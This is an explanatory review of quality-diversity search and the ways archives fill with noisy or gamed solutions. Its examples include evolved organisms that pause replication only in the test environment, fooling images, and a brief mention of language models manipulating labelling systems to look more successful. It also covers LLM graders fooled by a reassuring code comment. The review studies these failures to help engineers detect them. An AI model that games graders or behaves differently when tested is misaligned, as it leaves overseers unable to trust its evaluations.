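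*Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues, 2023) instead estimated the probability that each robot lands in its proper cell on a given run, and added up these probabilities over the corrected archive. In a grid of 1,024 cells, MAP-Elites had a median total of 13.4 on Ant and 19.8 on Walker. About 13 perfectly repeatable robots would match the Ant total. A procedure that started from an archive made by MAP-Elites and searched directly for repeatable behaviour reached 454 on Ant. Again, the grid had room for robots that were far more repeatable than those MAP-Elites kept.

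These results show that MAP-Elites fails to select steady robots, but they don't prove that it favours erratic ones. An algorithm that ignored variance would also keep many erratic robots if most candidates were erratic. Flageat and colleagues removed some of the complications by using a simulated arm for which every solution had a fitness of zero. Some arm positions had small descriptor errors and others had large ones, and both kinds could end up in the same cell. MAP-Elites did not select the steadier solutions across the grid, because every solution tied on fitness and nothing else in its rules favoured steadiness.

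The warehouse arithmetic gives good reason to expect the search to actually favour erratic behaviour when cells are hard to reach, and the Walker result is consistent with this. A more direct test would record the variance of every candidate a search produced and check whether the erratic ones took a disproportionately large share of cells.

Some erratic robots are also useful to the search. In the 2024 study, Flageat and colleagues suggest that reliable walkers are rare on Ant, and that most similar controllers tend to fall. A search may have to pass through unreliable controllers to find a reliable one. Methods that required consistency from the start often got stuck with small archives.

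### The noisy television

Researchers studying curiosity had met a similar problem. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A common way to encourage it to explore is to have it predict what it will observe next and reward it when the prediction is wrong. As the agent learns about a place, its errors there should shrink, leaving more reward to gain elsewhere. The main weakness of this method is that random events never become predictable, so they keep providing reward. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the method and this weakness to 1991.

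The usual illustration is a television that changes channel at random. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, explain that even a perfect model of the television leaves some error. One common reward is the surprise of an observation, $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability that the model gave it. If the model is perfect, the average reward equals the entropy of the event, a measure of its randomness. With eight equally likely channels and logarithms to base 2,

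$$\mathbb E[-\log_2 P]=\log_2 8=3\ \text{bits}.$$

The agent receives an average reward of 3 bits each time it changes the channel, however long it has been watching, but receives nothing for moving through a corridor it has learned to predict perfectly.

Burda and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a reward for reaching the room furthest from the start. Agents trained only on that reward never found the room. Agents with an added curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel. The agents learned far more slowly, although some eventually reached the goal consistently with enough training.

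Burda and colleagues note that a poor prediction model or missing information can cause the same problem as true randomness. The Ant robots with deterministic controllers are a comparable case, since their behaviour looks random to anyone who can't see the small differences in their starting positions. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) distinguishes noise that belongs to particular places from noise that the agent creates, as when it presses the button on the remote control.

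Randomness can keep producing prediction error indefinitely, but a MAP-Elites grid rewards novelty only when a robot enters an empty cell. In *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), half of a simulated grid world showed the agent 200 fresh random bits on every visit. The best possible prediction gives each bit a value of one half, which leaves an error of $\sqrt{200}\times0.5\approx7.07$ that no amount of training can reduce. In the warehouse grid, robots can enter an empty cell at most 100 times. After that, a wandering robot's changing descriptor only determines which elite it has to beat. But the cells it filled earlier remain in the archive, whereas an agent that leaves the noisy half of the world stops collecting the false reward.

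Novelty search has no fixed number of cells, so whether it saturates depends on its descriptor and its threshold. Suppose the descriptor is a distance between 0 and 100 metres, and the archive accepts a robot only if it is more than 5 metres from its nearest neighbour. At most 20 robots can ever enter, so the search soon stops rewarding random driving. Now suppose the descriptor lists whether the robot turned left or right at each of 50 junctions. There are $2^{50}$ possible lists, about a million billion, so a robot that chooses every turn at random will almost never repeat itself. Even after 10,000 runs, its next list will typically differ from the closest earlier one at about 12 junctions. Novelty search could keep rewarding this robot throughout any run of practical length.

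*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) draws a similar contrast between a television that flips among a few preset images and one that shows an endless series of new ones. Some exploration rewards could trap an agent permanently in front of the second television but not the first.

An archive without a fixed number of cells can also grow when chance plays no part. In *QD-Rec* (2026), a system for evolving recommendations, a language model judged whether each candidate was new compared with its nearest neighbours, and the archive did not require a minimum distance between entries. The archive grew throughout the search, but the average distance between its entries changed little after about the first 100 evaluations.

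## Can an archive fill with meaningless variety when nothing is random?

One warehouse robot always drives two laps of the shelves before it touches the dock, and another always drives three. They get different descriptors on every run, though the extra lap may be irrelevant to anything an engineer wants to know. Fresh evaluations would put both robots back in their original cells, so the corrected archive would match the recorded one and the QD-score loss would be zero. Checks for randomness therefore can't detect this kind of variety.

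### A maze with two walls missing

Lehman and Stanley gave a clear example by opening up a maze in which a simulated robot had to get past several dead ends to reach a goal. The descriptor was the robot's position at the end of the run. While walls enclosed the maze, novelty search solved it in 39 of 40 runs, and fitness-based search, which rewarded closeness to the goal, solved it in 3. After they removed two walls, the robot could drive off into empty space, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. Fitness-based search succeeded in 2 of 100, which is not significantly different.

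Final position is a good descriptor inside a maze, because a robot has to learn to avoid walls before it can end up somewhere new. Outside the maze, a robot can reach a new position just by driving in a slightly different direction. Suppose the maze is 20 metres square and a robot can drive 100 metres in a run. The maze covers 400 square metres, while a circle with a radius of 100 metres covers about 31,400. If novelty search spread the robots' final positions evenly over that circle, only about one in 80 would be in the maze.

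A MAP-Elites grid that covered only the maze would avoid this. If the grid also covered the open ground, nearly all its cells would lie outside the maze, and once those cells had filled, nearly all the parents would come from them.

### Rewarding novelty only above a minimum standard

In 2010 Lehman and Stanley proposed a remedy, minimal criteria novelty search. It scores novelty as before, but only for candidates that pass a test:

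$$s'(x)=\begin{cases}s(x) & \text{if } x \text{ meets the criterion}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the open maze, a robot that ended its run outside the maze scored zero. Across two maze tasks, the new method found solutions more consistently than plain novelty search or the fitness-based search.

The criterion has two drawbacks. First, until a candidate passes, every candidate scores zero, so the search picks parents at random. If one candidate in 10,000 passes, that phase will last about 10,000 evaluations, unless the engineer starts from a controller that already passes. Second, the criterion may be too strict. If it rejects 95 candidates in 100, those 95 simulations contribute nothing, and some of the rejected robots may have been one mutation away from something useful.

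A criterion that starts lenient can reduce both drawbacks. In *PMCNS*, Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2014) gradually raised the required fitness during the search. This outperformed both plain novelty search and fitness-based evolution in two tasks with simulated robot swarms.

For the warehouse, an obvious criterion is a positive margin, which would exclude robots that never reach the dock or that enter the red zone. But a robot that drives two laps and one that drives three both pass, so a minimum standard doesn't prevent pointless variety among candidates that satisfy the specification.

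### Which differences matter to a search

*Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (Kistemaker and Whiteson, 2011) offers a way to define whether a difference between two candidates matters, based on how likely their descendants are to reach each level of fitness after any number of mutations. A descriptor that separates candidates with the same prospects makes the search explore the same possibilities twice. The search may also neglect the more promising candidate if the descriptor merges two whose prospects differ.

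To test this, Kistemaker and Whiteson built a problem simple enough for them to calculate these prospects. Each candidate was a set of four points on a grid of 100 by 100 squares. All four points started in one corner, and the search had to move the first to the opposite corner. The other three had no effect on success. A mutation moved each point by up to three squares along each axis. They ran novelty search 70 times with each descriptor, allowing 2 million evaluations per run.

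| What the descriptor recorded | Result |
|---|---|
| The relevant point and three irrelevant ones | 29 of 70 runs failed |
| The relevant point and two irrelevant ones | 21 of 70 runs failed |
| The relevant point only | 63,440 evaluations on average |
| The relevant point, with squares of equal prospects merged | 27,427 evaluations on average |
| The relevant point, with squares of unequal prospects merged | 64 of 70 runs failed |

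One point can be in 10,000 positions, and four points can be in $10^{16}$ combinations. Novelty search with the longer descriptor had vastly more ways to find something new, almost all of them irrelevant.

The last two descriptors in the table have the same number of possible values, so that number can't explain the difference between them. Kistemaker and Whiteson made both by folding the grid in half. Folding along the line from start to goal merges each square with its mirror image, which is equally far from the goal and has the same prospects. Folding along the other diagonal merges the goal with the start, so the descriptor can't distinguish a candidate that reaches the goal from one that never left the start.

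They also tried merging neighbouring squares into larger blocks. This never made the search faster, because novelty search already treats neighbours as similar. Merging slowed the search once the blocks were wider than a typical mutation could cross.

On real problems, it is harder to predict which descriptor will work better. In three mazes, Kistemaker and Whiteson compared a descriptor that recorded only the robot's final position with one that recorded its position at eight moments. The shorter descriptor worked better in one maze, made no difference in another, and was substantially worse in the third, a star-shaped maze with many narrow corridors. Kistemaker and Whiteson speculate that many robots got stuck in the corridors and ended in nearly the same place, although their routes there gave their descendants different prospects.

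They conclude that finding a good descriptor may be as hard as solving the problem itself. Their definition is not a shortcut, because anyone who could calculate every candidate's prospects would already know the best solution.

### When more descriptors hide differences

An engineer who doesn't know which features matter might record as many as possible. This is sometimes harmless. Lehman and Stanley described each robot in the enclosed maze by its position at 200 moments, which makes 400 numbers, and novelty search did not get significantly worse. A robot can't jump across the maze between two moments, so most combinations of positions are impossible. Gomes (2013) found the same with a swarm of seven simulated robots. The descriptor had 50 numbers, but the robots' limited speed made each number depend on the one before, so the swarm could reach only a small part of the descriptor space.

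Long descriptors can also cause distortion, in which a large share of the possible solutions have nearly the same descriptor values. Even large changes to a solution may then leave it in the same cell, whereas in the open maze trivial changes to a robot produced new descriptors.

Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces*, explain how this stalls CMA-MAE, a leading QD algorithm. CMA-MAE stores a number for each cell, which rises as good solutions land there, and ranks each new candidate by

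$$\Delta = f - t,$$

where $f$ is the candidate's fitness and $t$ is the number stored for its cell. High values of $\Delta$ steer the search towards regions it has not yet explored. Suppose two candidates both have a fitness of 1 and land in a cell where $t$ is 0.6. Both get 0.4, even if one of them is right next to an empty cell, so the search can't tell which way to go.

Cells also get wider as descriptors are added, if the number of cells stays fixed. With two descriptors, a grid of 10,000 cells can divide each descriptor into 100 bands, so a cell spans 1 per cent of each range. With ten descriptors, each gets only about 2.5 bands, and a cell spans about 40 per cent of each range. In one test with ten descriptors, each batch of 540 candidates generated by CMA-MAE eventually landed in only about 30 different cells.

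Discount Model Search replaces the stored numbers with a small neural network that estimates $t$ at every point. It might estimate 0.6 for the first candidate and 0.5 for the one beside the empty cell, so the second would rank higher. Tjanaka and colleagues compared the algorithms on an artificial problem whose descriptors place most solutions in the middle of the range. The table shows the average share of cells filled over 20 runs.

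| Algorithm | 2 descriptors | 10 descriptors | 20 descriptors | 50 descriptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 50.8% | 2.4% | 35.6% | 40.9% |
| CMA-MAE | 81.0% | 7.0% | 9.1% | 24.2% |
| Discount Model Search | 95.9% | 89.2% | 96.0% | 87.0% |

The new method filled far more cells, but training the network takes time. With ten descriptors, a run took 876 seconds, compared with 334 for CMA-MAE. The number of descriptors alone doesn't predict the difficulty, since both older algorithms did better with 50 than with 10.

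Another test by Tjanaka and colleagues also shows that a full archive can mean little. The algorithms arranged triangles to imitate 1,000 pictures of handwritten digits, with all 784 pixels of each resulting image as the descriptor. Even plain MAP-Elites filled 98 per cent of the cells. The researchers attribute this to the similarity of the digits, which lets an algorithm fill the archive with images that differ only slightly.

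Discount Model Search helps a search reach more descriptor values, and it would work just as well if the descriptor measured something irrelevant.

### Two thousand routes to one loophole

Suppose an engineer adds a descriptor to the warehouse search that records which of 12 aisles the robot drives through. There are $2^{12}=4{,}096$ combinations. If half of them are feasible in 100 seconds, this descriptor alone makes room for 2,048 touch-and-go robots. Each would repeat its own route on every run, and all of them would leave the dock uncharged for the same reason. Robots that park and charge normally could fill the same cells with 2,048 harmless routes.

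Suppose there is a second loophole. A robot that backs onto the pad satisfies both rules, but its charging contacts face the wrong way, so it stays parked and never charges. The aisle descriptor doesn't reveal this. If this robot takes the same route as a touch-and-go robot and has an equal margin, the search discards whichever it finds second. *Meta-Diversity Search in Complex Systems, A Recipe for Artificial Open-Endedness?* (2023) describes the general risk that results that are highly diverse by one descriptor may be poorly diverse by another that matters just as much.

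A descriptor for how much charge the robot gained would separate both kinds of uncharged robot from the ones that charge. But an engineer who had thought of measuring charge could have put it in the specification. Loophole searches are most useful for catching what nobody thought to specify, which is also when the right descriptor is hardest to choose. A reasonable compromise is to record features close to the task's purpose, such as the time spent on the pad and the direction the robot faces there, which might expose a problem that nobody predicted.

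The irrelevant routes also slow the search. Suppose only one stored robot, which reverses out of an aisle, can produce the backwards parker, and one in 100 of its mutated copies does so. MAP-Elites picks parents uniformly, so finding the backwards parker takes about 205,000 cycles on average with 2,048 occupied cells, compared with about 2,000 with 20. However, a grid that merged all the routes might have discarded the reversing robot before it had any offspring.

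### The stepping-stone defence

Advocates of QD search would keep the extra routes because some may later prove useful. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes stepping stones as waypoints that nobody knows ahead of time and that may not look more and more like the final solution. If so, an engineer can't safely decide in advance which variety is useless.

Keeping diverse solutions can provably help optimization on some problems. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) compares MAP-Elites with an algorithm that stores equally many solutions but keeps only the fittest. In one problem, the algorithms must choose a limited number of items with the highest combined value, where each item adds less value to a larger set. MAP-Elites reaches at least 63 per cent of the best possible value in a practical time on average. On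 some versions of the problem, the other algorithm needs exponentially long to reach about 50 per cent. MAP-Elites does better because it keeps the best set it has found of each size, and good large sets can be built from good small ones. The descriptor is the number of items chosen, which is directly relevant to the problem, so the proof doesn't show that irrelevant descriptors help.

Gomes's swarm comes closer to the warehouse case. The robots had to gather in one place, and novelty search often found wall-based solutions that fitness-based evolution did not explore. Gomes argues that the robots first had to learn to follow walls. Wall-following scatters them around the arena and gives them low fitness, so a strict minimum standard might have eliminated them. But Gomes inferred this path from the finished behaviour and the way fitness was scored, not by tracing the robots' ancestors.

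Other researchers have traced the ancestry of an archive's champions. In an archive of evolved sounds, *Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation* (2026) found that 63.2 per cent of new champions descended from the champion of a different class of sound, compared with 17.9 per cent in an earlier study. Counts of such switches are hard to interpret because they depend on how the descriptor divides up the archive. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) reports far more switches when the search periodically retrained a learned descriptor than when it kept the descriptor fixed.

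A high count of replacements across cells can also arise by chance. In an archive of 100 cells, if offspring replaced elites at random, 99 per cent of replacements would happen outside the parent's cell. Dean and Cheney (2023) make this comparison in *Many-objective Optimization via Voting for Elites*, for a search that evolved images to score well on 14 measures of quality. The search judged candidates for each cell by a different subset of the measures. With three measures per cell, 96.4 per cent of replacements crossed into another cell and the best image had an overall fitness of 1.22. With 11, 98.6 per cent crossed but the best fitness was 1.15, so more crossing did not mean better results.

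Dean and Cheney also ran a more informative test, in which offspring could replace only their own parents. With five measures per cell, the best fitness fell significantly, from 1.19 to 1.09, so movement between cells did help the search. But every cell in this experiment rewarded part of the final goal, so the result supports keeping relevant variety and does not settle the question about the aisles.

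The grid experiment by Kistemaker and Whiteson is the best evidence against keeping irrelevant variety, since removing the irrelevant points made novelty search much more reliable. But each point moved independently of the others, so the irrelevant ones could never have served as stepping stones. In the warehouse, the same controller steers the robot through the aisles and onto the pad, so a change in how it does one can affect how it does the other.

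An engineer could settle the question for a particular task by running three searches with the same number of evaluations. The first would use the aisle descriptor, the second would omit it, and the third would replace it with an arbitrary label, calculated from the controller's numbers, that creates about as many cells. The engineer would then compare how many different loopholes each search found, not how many cells it filled. If the second search found the most, keeping different routes wasted evaluations. If the first and third did equally well and both beat the second, the benefit came from storing more robots, not from the routes. The results would show that variety in the routes led to loopholes only if the first search clearly beat both of the others. Even then, the engineer could keep all the routes during the search and group them by loophole before reading the results.

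## How do solutions reach a descriptor value by a trick?

Descriptor gaming occurs when a solution reaches a descriptor value without the kind of behaviour that an engineer wanted the value to indicate. This can happen even when the descriptor measures something relevant and gives the same value on every run. Suppose the engineer running the warehouse search chose distance travelled to separate robots that roam the building from robots that stay near the dock. A robot can also cover a long distance by driving in circles.

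Descriptor gaming doesn't require a motive, despite the name. MAP-Elites doesn't reward high descriptor values, but a trick can still enter the archive because it is easier to find than the intended behaviour, and stay there because it has higher fitness.

Simple tricks are often easy to find. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. They wanted to see whether evolution would find a well-known design that steers smoothly towards it, but some of the robots spun their way there instead. Spinning controllers occupied an extremely large part of the search space, whereas smooth steering required a delicate balance between the wheels.

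A trick can also score better because it avoids the risks of the intended behaviour. Suppose a warehouse robot reaches the pad after 35 metres, drives eight circles with a radius of 1 metre beside it, and then parks on the pad and charges. The circles add about 50 metres, which puts the robot in the band for 80 to 90 metres. It stays well clear of the red zone, with a margin of 0.4. Another robot touches the pad and then drives 50 metres to the far end of the building without charging, passing within 0.2 metres of the red zone, so its margin is only 0.2. If both spend less than 10 seconds near the shelves, they compete for the same cell, and the search discards the second robot, which found a real loophole, and keeps the harmless first one, whose distance is misleading.

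### An average that repetition can raise

The drone swarms gamed their exploration descriptor in much the same way when it was the average number of visits per square. Engebraaten and colleagues report that using the average produced swarms that just alternated between two squares. They later changed the descriptor to the median.

Suppose the drones make 1,000 moves in an area of 100 squares, and each move counts as a visit to the square the drone enters. The average number of visits per square is 1,000 divided by 100, or 10, no matter which squares the drones visit.

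| How the drones move | Average visits per square | Median visits per square |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep all 100 squares evenly | 10 | 10 |
| Alternate between two squares | 10 | 0 |
| Sweep 51 squares evenly and ignore the rest | 10 | About 20 |

The median stays at zero unless the drones visit at least half of the squares. But as the last row shows, a swarm that ignores 49 squares gets about twice the value of one that covers the whole area. This result is calculated, not observed, but a search could find such a swarm. Counting the squares that drones visited at least five times would fix this, since ignoring a square could then only lower the value.

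The median had practical drawbacks too. It is always a whole number, so the researchers had to design the bins carefully to avoid ones that no swarm could fill. It also rises slowly. When a swarm was changing from one behaviour to another, the median rarely got above zero in the time available, so the researchers tracked these changes with the rate at which total visits increased. This rate often spiked during the change because the drones moved quickly as they rearranged themselves. No search was selecting for the spike, but it came from the same weakness that affected the original average, which counts any movement between squares as exploration.

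The swarm's location descriptor, the variance of its estimates of the transmitter's position, had a different weakness. Variance measures how closely the estimates agree with one another, which is only part of how wrong they are:

$$\text{mean squared error}=\text{variance}+\text{bias}^2,$$

where the bias is the distance from the average estimate to the true position. Suppose one swarm's estimates have a standard deviation of 3 metres but centre on a point 40 metres from the transmitter. Another swarm's estimates have a standard deviation of 15 metres and centre on the transmitter itself. The variances are 9 and 225, so the first swarm appears far better at the job. Its typical error is about 40 metres, compared with 15 for the second.

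Engebraaten and colleagues say this can happen in some very specific cases, but that variance usually falls as the estimates approach the true position. They describe a possible failure, whereas the alternating swarms actually appeared. The failure is also easy to avoid in a simulation, because the program stores the transmitter's position and can measure the error directly.

### A sensor that misses the relevant event

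The six-legged robot that walked on its elbows exploited a sensor that covered only part of each leg. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) wanted a damaged robot to find a new way of walking within two minutes. They first used MAP-Elites to build an archive of gaits in simulation, where fitness was the distance the robot moved forward in 5 seconds. A damaged robot then tried promising gaits from the archive until one worked well enough.

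The simulator recorded every 30 milliseconds whether each leg was touching the ground, and the descriptor was the fraction of readings with contact for each leg. The researchers divided each fraction into five levels from 0 to 1, which made $5^6=15{,}625$ cells. A finished archive held about 13,000 gaits, so more than 2,000 cells remained empty.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* explains how the robot could reach the cell for no contact by any leg. Only foot contact counted, so the robot could push with its elbows without registering any. The simulator also ignored the first few tenths of a second, so that the descriptor would reflect the steady gait and not the starting position. The robot could therefore begin the run on its feet, flip over, and still register zero.

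A coarse grid can create a similar gap. If the program rounds each average to the nearest of the five levels, a foot can touch the ground for up to 12.5 per cent of the run and still count as never touching it. The elbow-walker kept its feet in the air, so it didn't need this rounding, but another gait might.

Cully and colleagues treated foot contact as a measure of how much the robot uses each leg. In one example, a robot had lost its middle left leg, and they looked for good gaits in cells where that leg made little contact. The elbow gait has no foot contact but may depend on every leg, so a damaged robot that relied on the descriptor might choose a gait it could no longer perform.

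For this purpose the mistake would waste little time, because the robot tests each gait before adopting it, and a test takes about 8 seconds. The choice of descriptor also made little difference. In simulation, Cully and colleagues built some archives with six descriptors chosen at random from a list of 63. After 17 trials, damaged robots using these archives walked at a median speed of 0.232 metres per second, compared with 0.241 for those using foot-contact archives. The mistake would matter more to someone searching an archive for loopholes, because they may rely on the descriptors to decide which entries to examine. Foot contact remains a standard choice, and *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) uses it as the example of a descriptor.

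Measuring a different part of the body doesn't always solve the problem. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how Krcah evolved virtual creatures to jump, using the greatest height of the centre of gravity as fitness. Some creatures scored well by being tall towers that never moved. Krcah then measured the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures grew into long poles with a heavy head. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air, and their scores rose nearly tenfold. Krcah used both measures as fitness, but a descriptor based on either would have allowed the same tricks.

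A solution may also behave differently while it is being measured. In another case from the same collection, Charles Ofria tried to prevent digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster by measuring each mutant in a separate test environment and removing any that replicated faster than its parent. Organisms then evolved that stopped replicating whenever they received the test environment's fixed inputs. Ofria replaced these with random inputs like those of the normal environment, but replication still sped up because some organisms now used a faster method at random, only part of the time. An organism needed to pass only one evaluation, so one that used the faster method half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing and could replicate faster afterwards.

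### A classifier that is confidently wrong

No simple sensor can record what a picture shows, so researchers have used trained classifiers. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used MAP-Elites to evolve images for AlexNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The archive held one image per class. AlexNet gave every new image a confidence for each class, and the new image replaced the stored one wherever its confidence was higher.

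The researchers had hoped for recognisable pictures, but most were unrecognisable, even though the classifier often gave them a confidence above 99 per cent. When a small network drew the images as regular patterns, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes reached 88 per cent after 5,000 generations. When the search mutated pixels separately, the median was only 22 per cent after 20,000 generations, but 45 classes still had images that looked like static and scored at least 99 per cent.

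Nguyen and colleagues suggest that AlexNet had learned what separates one class from another, so an image needed only the distinguishing features of a starfish, not the whole animal. The winning starfish image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Many images repeated the same element, and removing some of the copies often lowered AlexNet's confidence a little, so repetition could raise the measurement, as it could with the average number of visits.

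AlexNet supplied both the classes and the scores, so one trick could game both. In this version of MAP-Elites, every image competes for every class's cell and wins only through AlexNet's confidence in that class, so the search directly gamed the fitness. But the confidences for all the classes add up to 1, so an image with a confidence above 0.5 for starfish must also have starfish as its predicted label. If a score that high is false, the label is false too, and the same trick has also gamed the descriptor.

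*Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* describes early systems that also used one network for both measurements. The network's labels defined the cells, and its confidence was the fitness. A separate fitness score would give some protection. If people rated how much each image resembled a starfish, a false label could still put static in the starfish cell, but any recognisable starfish would replace it.

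Requiring higher confidence is unlikely to help, because ordinary images get very high confidence too. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median confidence above 99.999 per cent for a classifier tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. *Hierarchical Behavioral Repertoires with Unsupervised Descriptors* (2018) reports that the same approach also evolved images that looked like strawberries, televisions and doughnuts. An archive can therefore contain real successes and tricks with similar scores.

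Some of the tricks fail on a second classifier. When Nguyen and colleagues showed the pattern images to another copy of the network, trained from a different random start, it gave the same label to about 64 per cent of them. Both copies were at least 99 per cent confident in the same label for only 6 per cent. Networks with different designs agreed on about a fifth. But when the search used the average confidence of three different networks as its fitness, it still found images scoring at least 90 per cent in 231 classes. Extra classifiers are a stronger check if the search can't use their scores.

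The researchers also tried training a new network with an extra class for fooling images. A fresh search then reached a median confidence of 12 per cent, down from 88 per cent. But the new network also put 45 of 70 recognisable images from Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures using the same kind of pattern generator, in the fooling class. The network had partly learned to detect the generator, so using it as a filter would remove good images along with bad ones. For networks that read handwritten digits, 15 rounds of retraining did not help.

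Newer networks have the same weakness. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated both searches on AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. It also introduced a simpler method of the same name, which starts with a black image, changes one random pixel value at a time, and keeps a change only if it raises the confidence for the chosen class. The table gives the median confidence across the 1,000 classes.

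| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, original settings | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| Patterns, longer search | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| Separate pixels, original settings | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Separate pixels, longer search | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| SPOOF | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

ViT-B/16 was generally the easiest to fool, so a more accurate classifier is not necessarily a safer descriptor. SPOOF fooled the classifiers by changing fewer than 4 per cent of the pixels and used no archive, so the weakness is in the classifiers and not in QD search, although MAP-Elites does find a trick for every class in one run.

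Gupta and colleagues found that retraining gave only partial resistance. With an added class for fooling images, the median for patterns fell from 90.8 to 84.0 per cent on AlexNet and rose from 51.6 to 60.1 per cent on ResNet-50. But they retrained only the last layer of each network, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained a new network, so it remains unclear whether full retraining would protect the newer designs. Other learned systems can also be vulnerable. Dharna and colleagues mention language models that manipulate labelling systems to appear more successful.

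### Which intent does a trick violate?

The engineer has one purpose for the descriptor and another for the specification, and a trick can defeat either one alone. In the warehouse, distance should show how far the robot roams, and the two rules should ensure that it charges safely. All four robots below satisfy the written rules, and the simulator records their distances correctly.

| What the robot does | Does it roam the building? | Does it charge? | Intent violated |
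|---|---|---|---|
| Circles beside the dock, then parks and charges | No | Yes | Descriptor's |
| Touches the dock, then crosses the building | Yes | No | Specification's |
| Touches the dock, then circles beside it | No | No | Both |
| Takes a long route through the building in reverse, then parks and charges | Yes | Yes | Neither |

A search for loopholes should report both robots that fail to charge. The circling robot's distance is misleading, but its behavior still shows that the rules don't cover charge. An engineer who removed every robot with a gamed descriptor would lose that finding. A better fix is to correct the descriptor, for instance by counting the different parts of the floor each robot visits, and then place the robot again.

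*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a robot arm that got around an experimental restriction without gaming a descriptor. Researchers used MAP-Elites to find ways of moving a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They then disabled the gripper so that it couldn't open or close, and expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. Instead, the search found ways to strike the box so that it forced the gripper open and became wedged inside, which let the arm carry it to many places. The recorded locations were accurate because the box did reach them.

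The drone swarm's descriptors also measured how well it did its jobs, so a swarm that gamed the exploration descriptor by alternating between two squares also failed to explore. The fitness score rewarded weak forces, so it could not show this failure.

The elbow-walking robot is harder to classify because it depends on what the researchers wanted. If the descriptor was only supposed to record foot contact, and the robot only had to move forward, the gait violates neither the descriptor's intent nor the specification's. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* lists it among legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations, which fits this reading. If foot contact was supposed to show how much the robot relies on each leg, the gait violates the descriptor's intent. It could also violate the specification's intent if the robot has to stay upright. The physical robot measured its speed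 with a camera mounted on top, and Cully and colleagues found that flipping over could produce errors of several metres.

Before the search begins, an engineer therefore needs to write down what each descriptor value should indicate. This is harder when a program chooses the descriptors, as in *AutoQD* (2025), which learns them because designing them by hand takes expertise and can miss interesting variation. But if nobody has said what a value should indicate, an engineer has no stated intent to check a suspected trick against.

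It also helps to list the cells you expect to stay empty, and why. The elbow-walker was so informative because the team had believed its cell was impossible to fill. The gait showed that the robot could move without using its feet, and that foot contact didn't capture every way of using a leg. A filter that deleted "impossible" descriptor values as errors would have removed this gait, so entries in those cells are among the first an engineer should watch on video.

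## What changes when a language model writes, labels or grades the candidates?

In the warehouse search so far, random mutation changes the controllers, a simulator measures distance and time, and a formula calculates the margin. A language model can take over any of these jobs. It can write a new controller as a program, label the strategy from a record of the run, or grade how well the robot did, and it makes different kinds of errors in each job. Engineers use models this way mostly for candidates that are hard to score with a formula, such as stories and puzzles.

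A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and picking one at random according to those probabilities, so the same instructions can produce different text each time. If the text is a controller program, the search stores it, and the robot it controls is as repeatable as any other. But if a language model steers the robot during the run, the robot may behave differently every time, like the wandering robot.

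Sampling can also distort fitness. *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) describes ACES, a system based on MAP-Elites that fills an archive with Python puzzles. Fitness is a puzzle's difficulty, measured as the percentage of a language model's 50 attempts that fail. ACES discards puzzles that the model never solves. A puzzle that the model solves 10 per cent of the time should score 90, but it has about a 3 per cent chance of being solved exactly once in 50 attempts, which scores 98. A search that tests thousands of such puzzles will store many scores inflated by chance.

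Pourcel and colleagues also describe a possible trick, which they have not observed, in which a puzzle accepts each answer at random with a probability of 1 in 50. Such a puzzle would have about a 64 per cent chance of passing the solvability test, and would then look extremely hard.

### Random errors and blind spots

Suppose a language model grades the robot that cuts through the red zone. If the grader gives a wrong verdict at random 10 per cent of the time, a majority of five verdicts is wrong only about 0.9 per cent of the time. Now suppose the grader also sees the controller's program, and passes any robot whose program contains the comment "keeps clear of people". If this robot's program contains it, all five verdicts will be wrong, and collecting more verdicts will not correct the error.

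Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how much a language model's verdicts vary when it repeats the same comparison. Two small, older OpenAI models compared pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. On average, 13.6 per cent of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that question. The order of the two answers also varied between trials, which may explain some of the reversals. The majority of 11 verdicts matched the 50-trial majority with 95 per cent probability, but the 50-trial majority may itself be wrong.

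In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared judges' verdicts with known correct answers. On a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, the smallest judge they tested was right 46.3 per cent of the time with one vote and 48.2 per cent with five. Repeated votes from judges in its family had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97.

Their statistical model explains why repeating the judge's vote improves accuracy so little. In the model, the judge has a separate probability of getting each question right, and a high correlation between repeated votes means that most of these probabilities are close to 0 or 1. If a judge is right 80 per cent of the time overall, a majority of five independent votes would be right 94 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.7, the majority would be right only 81 per cent of the time.

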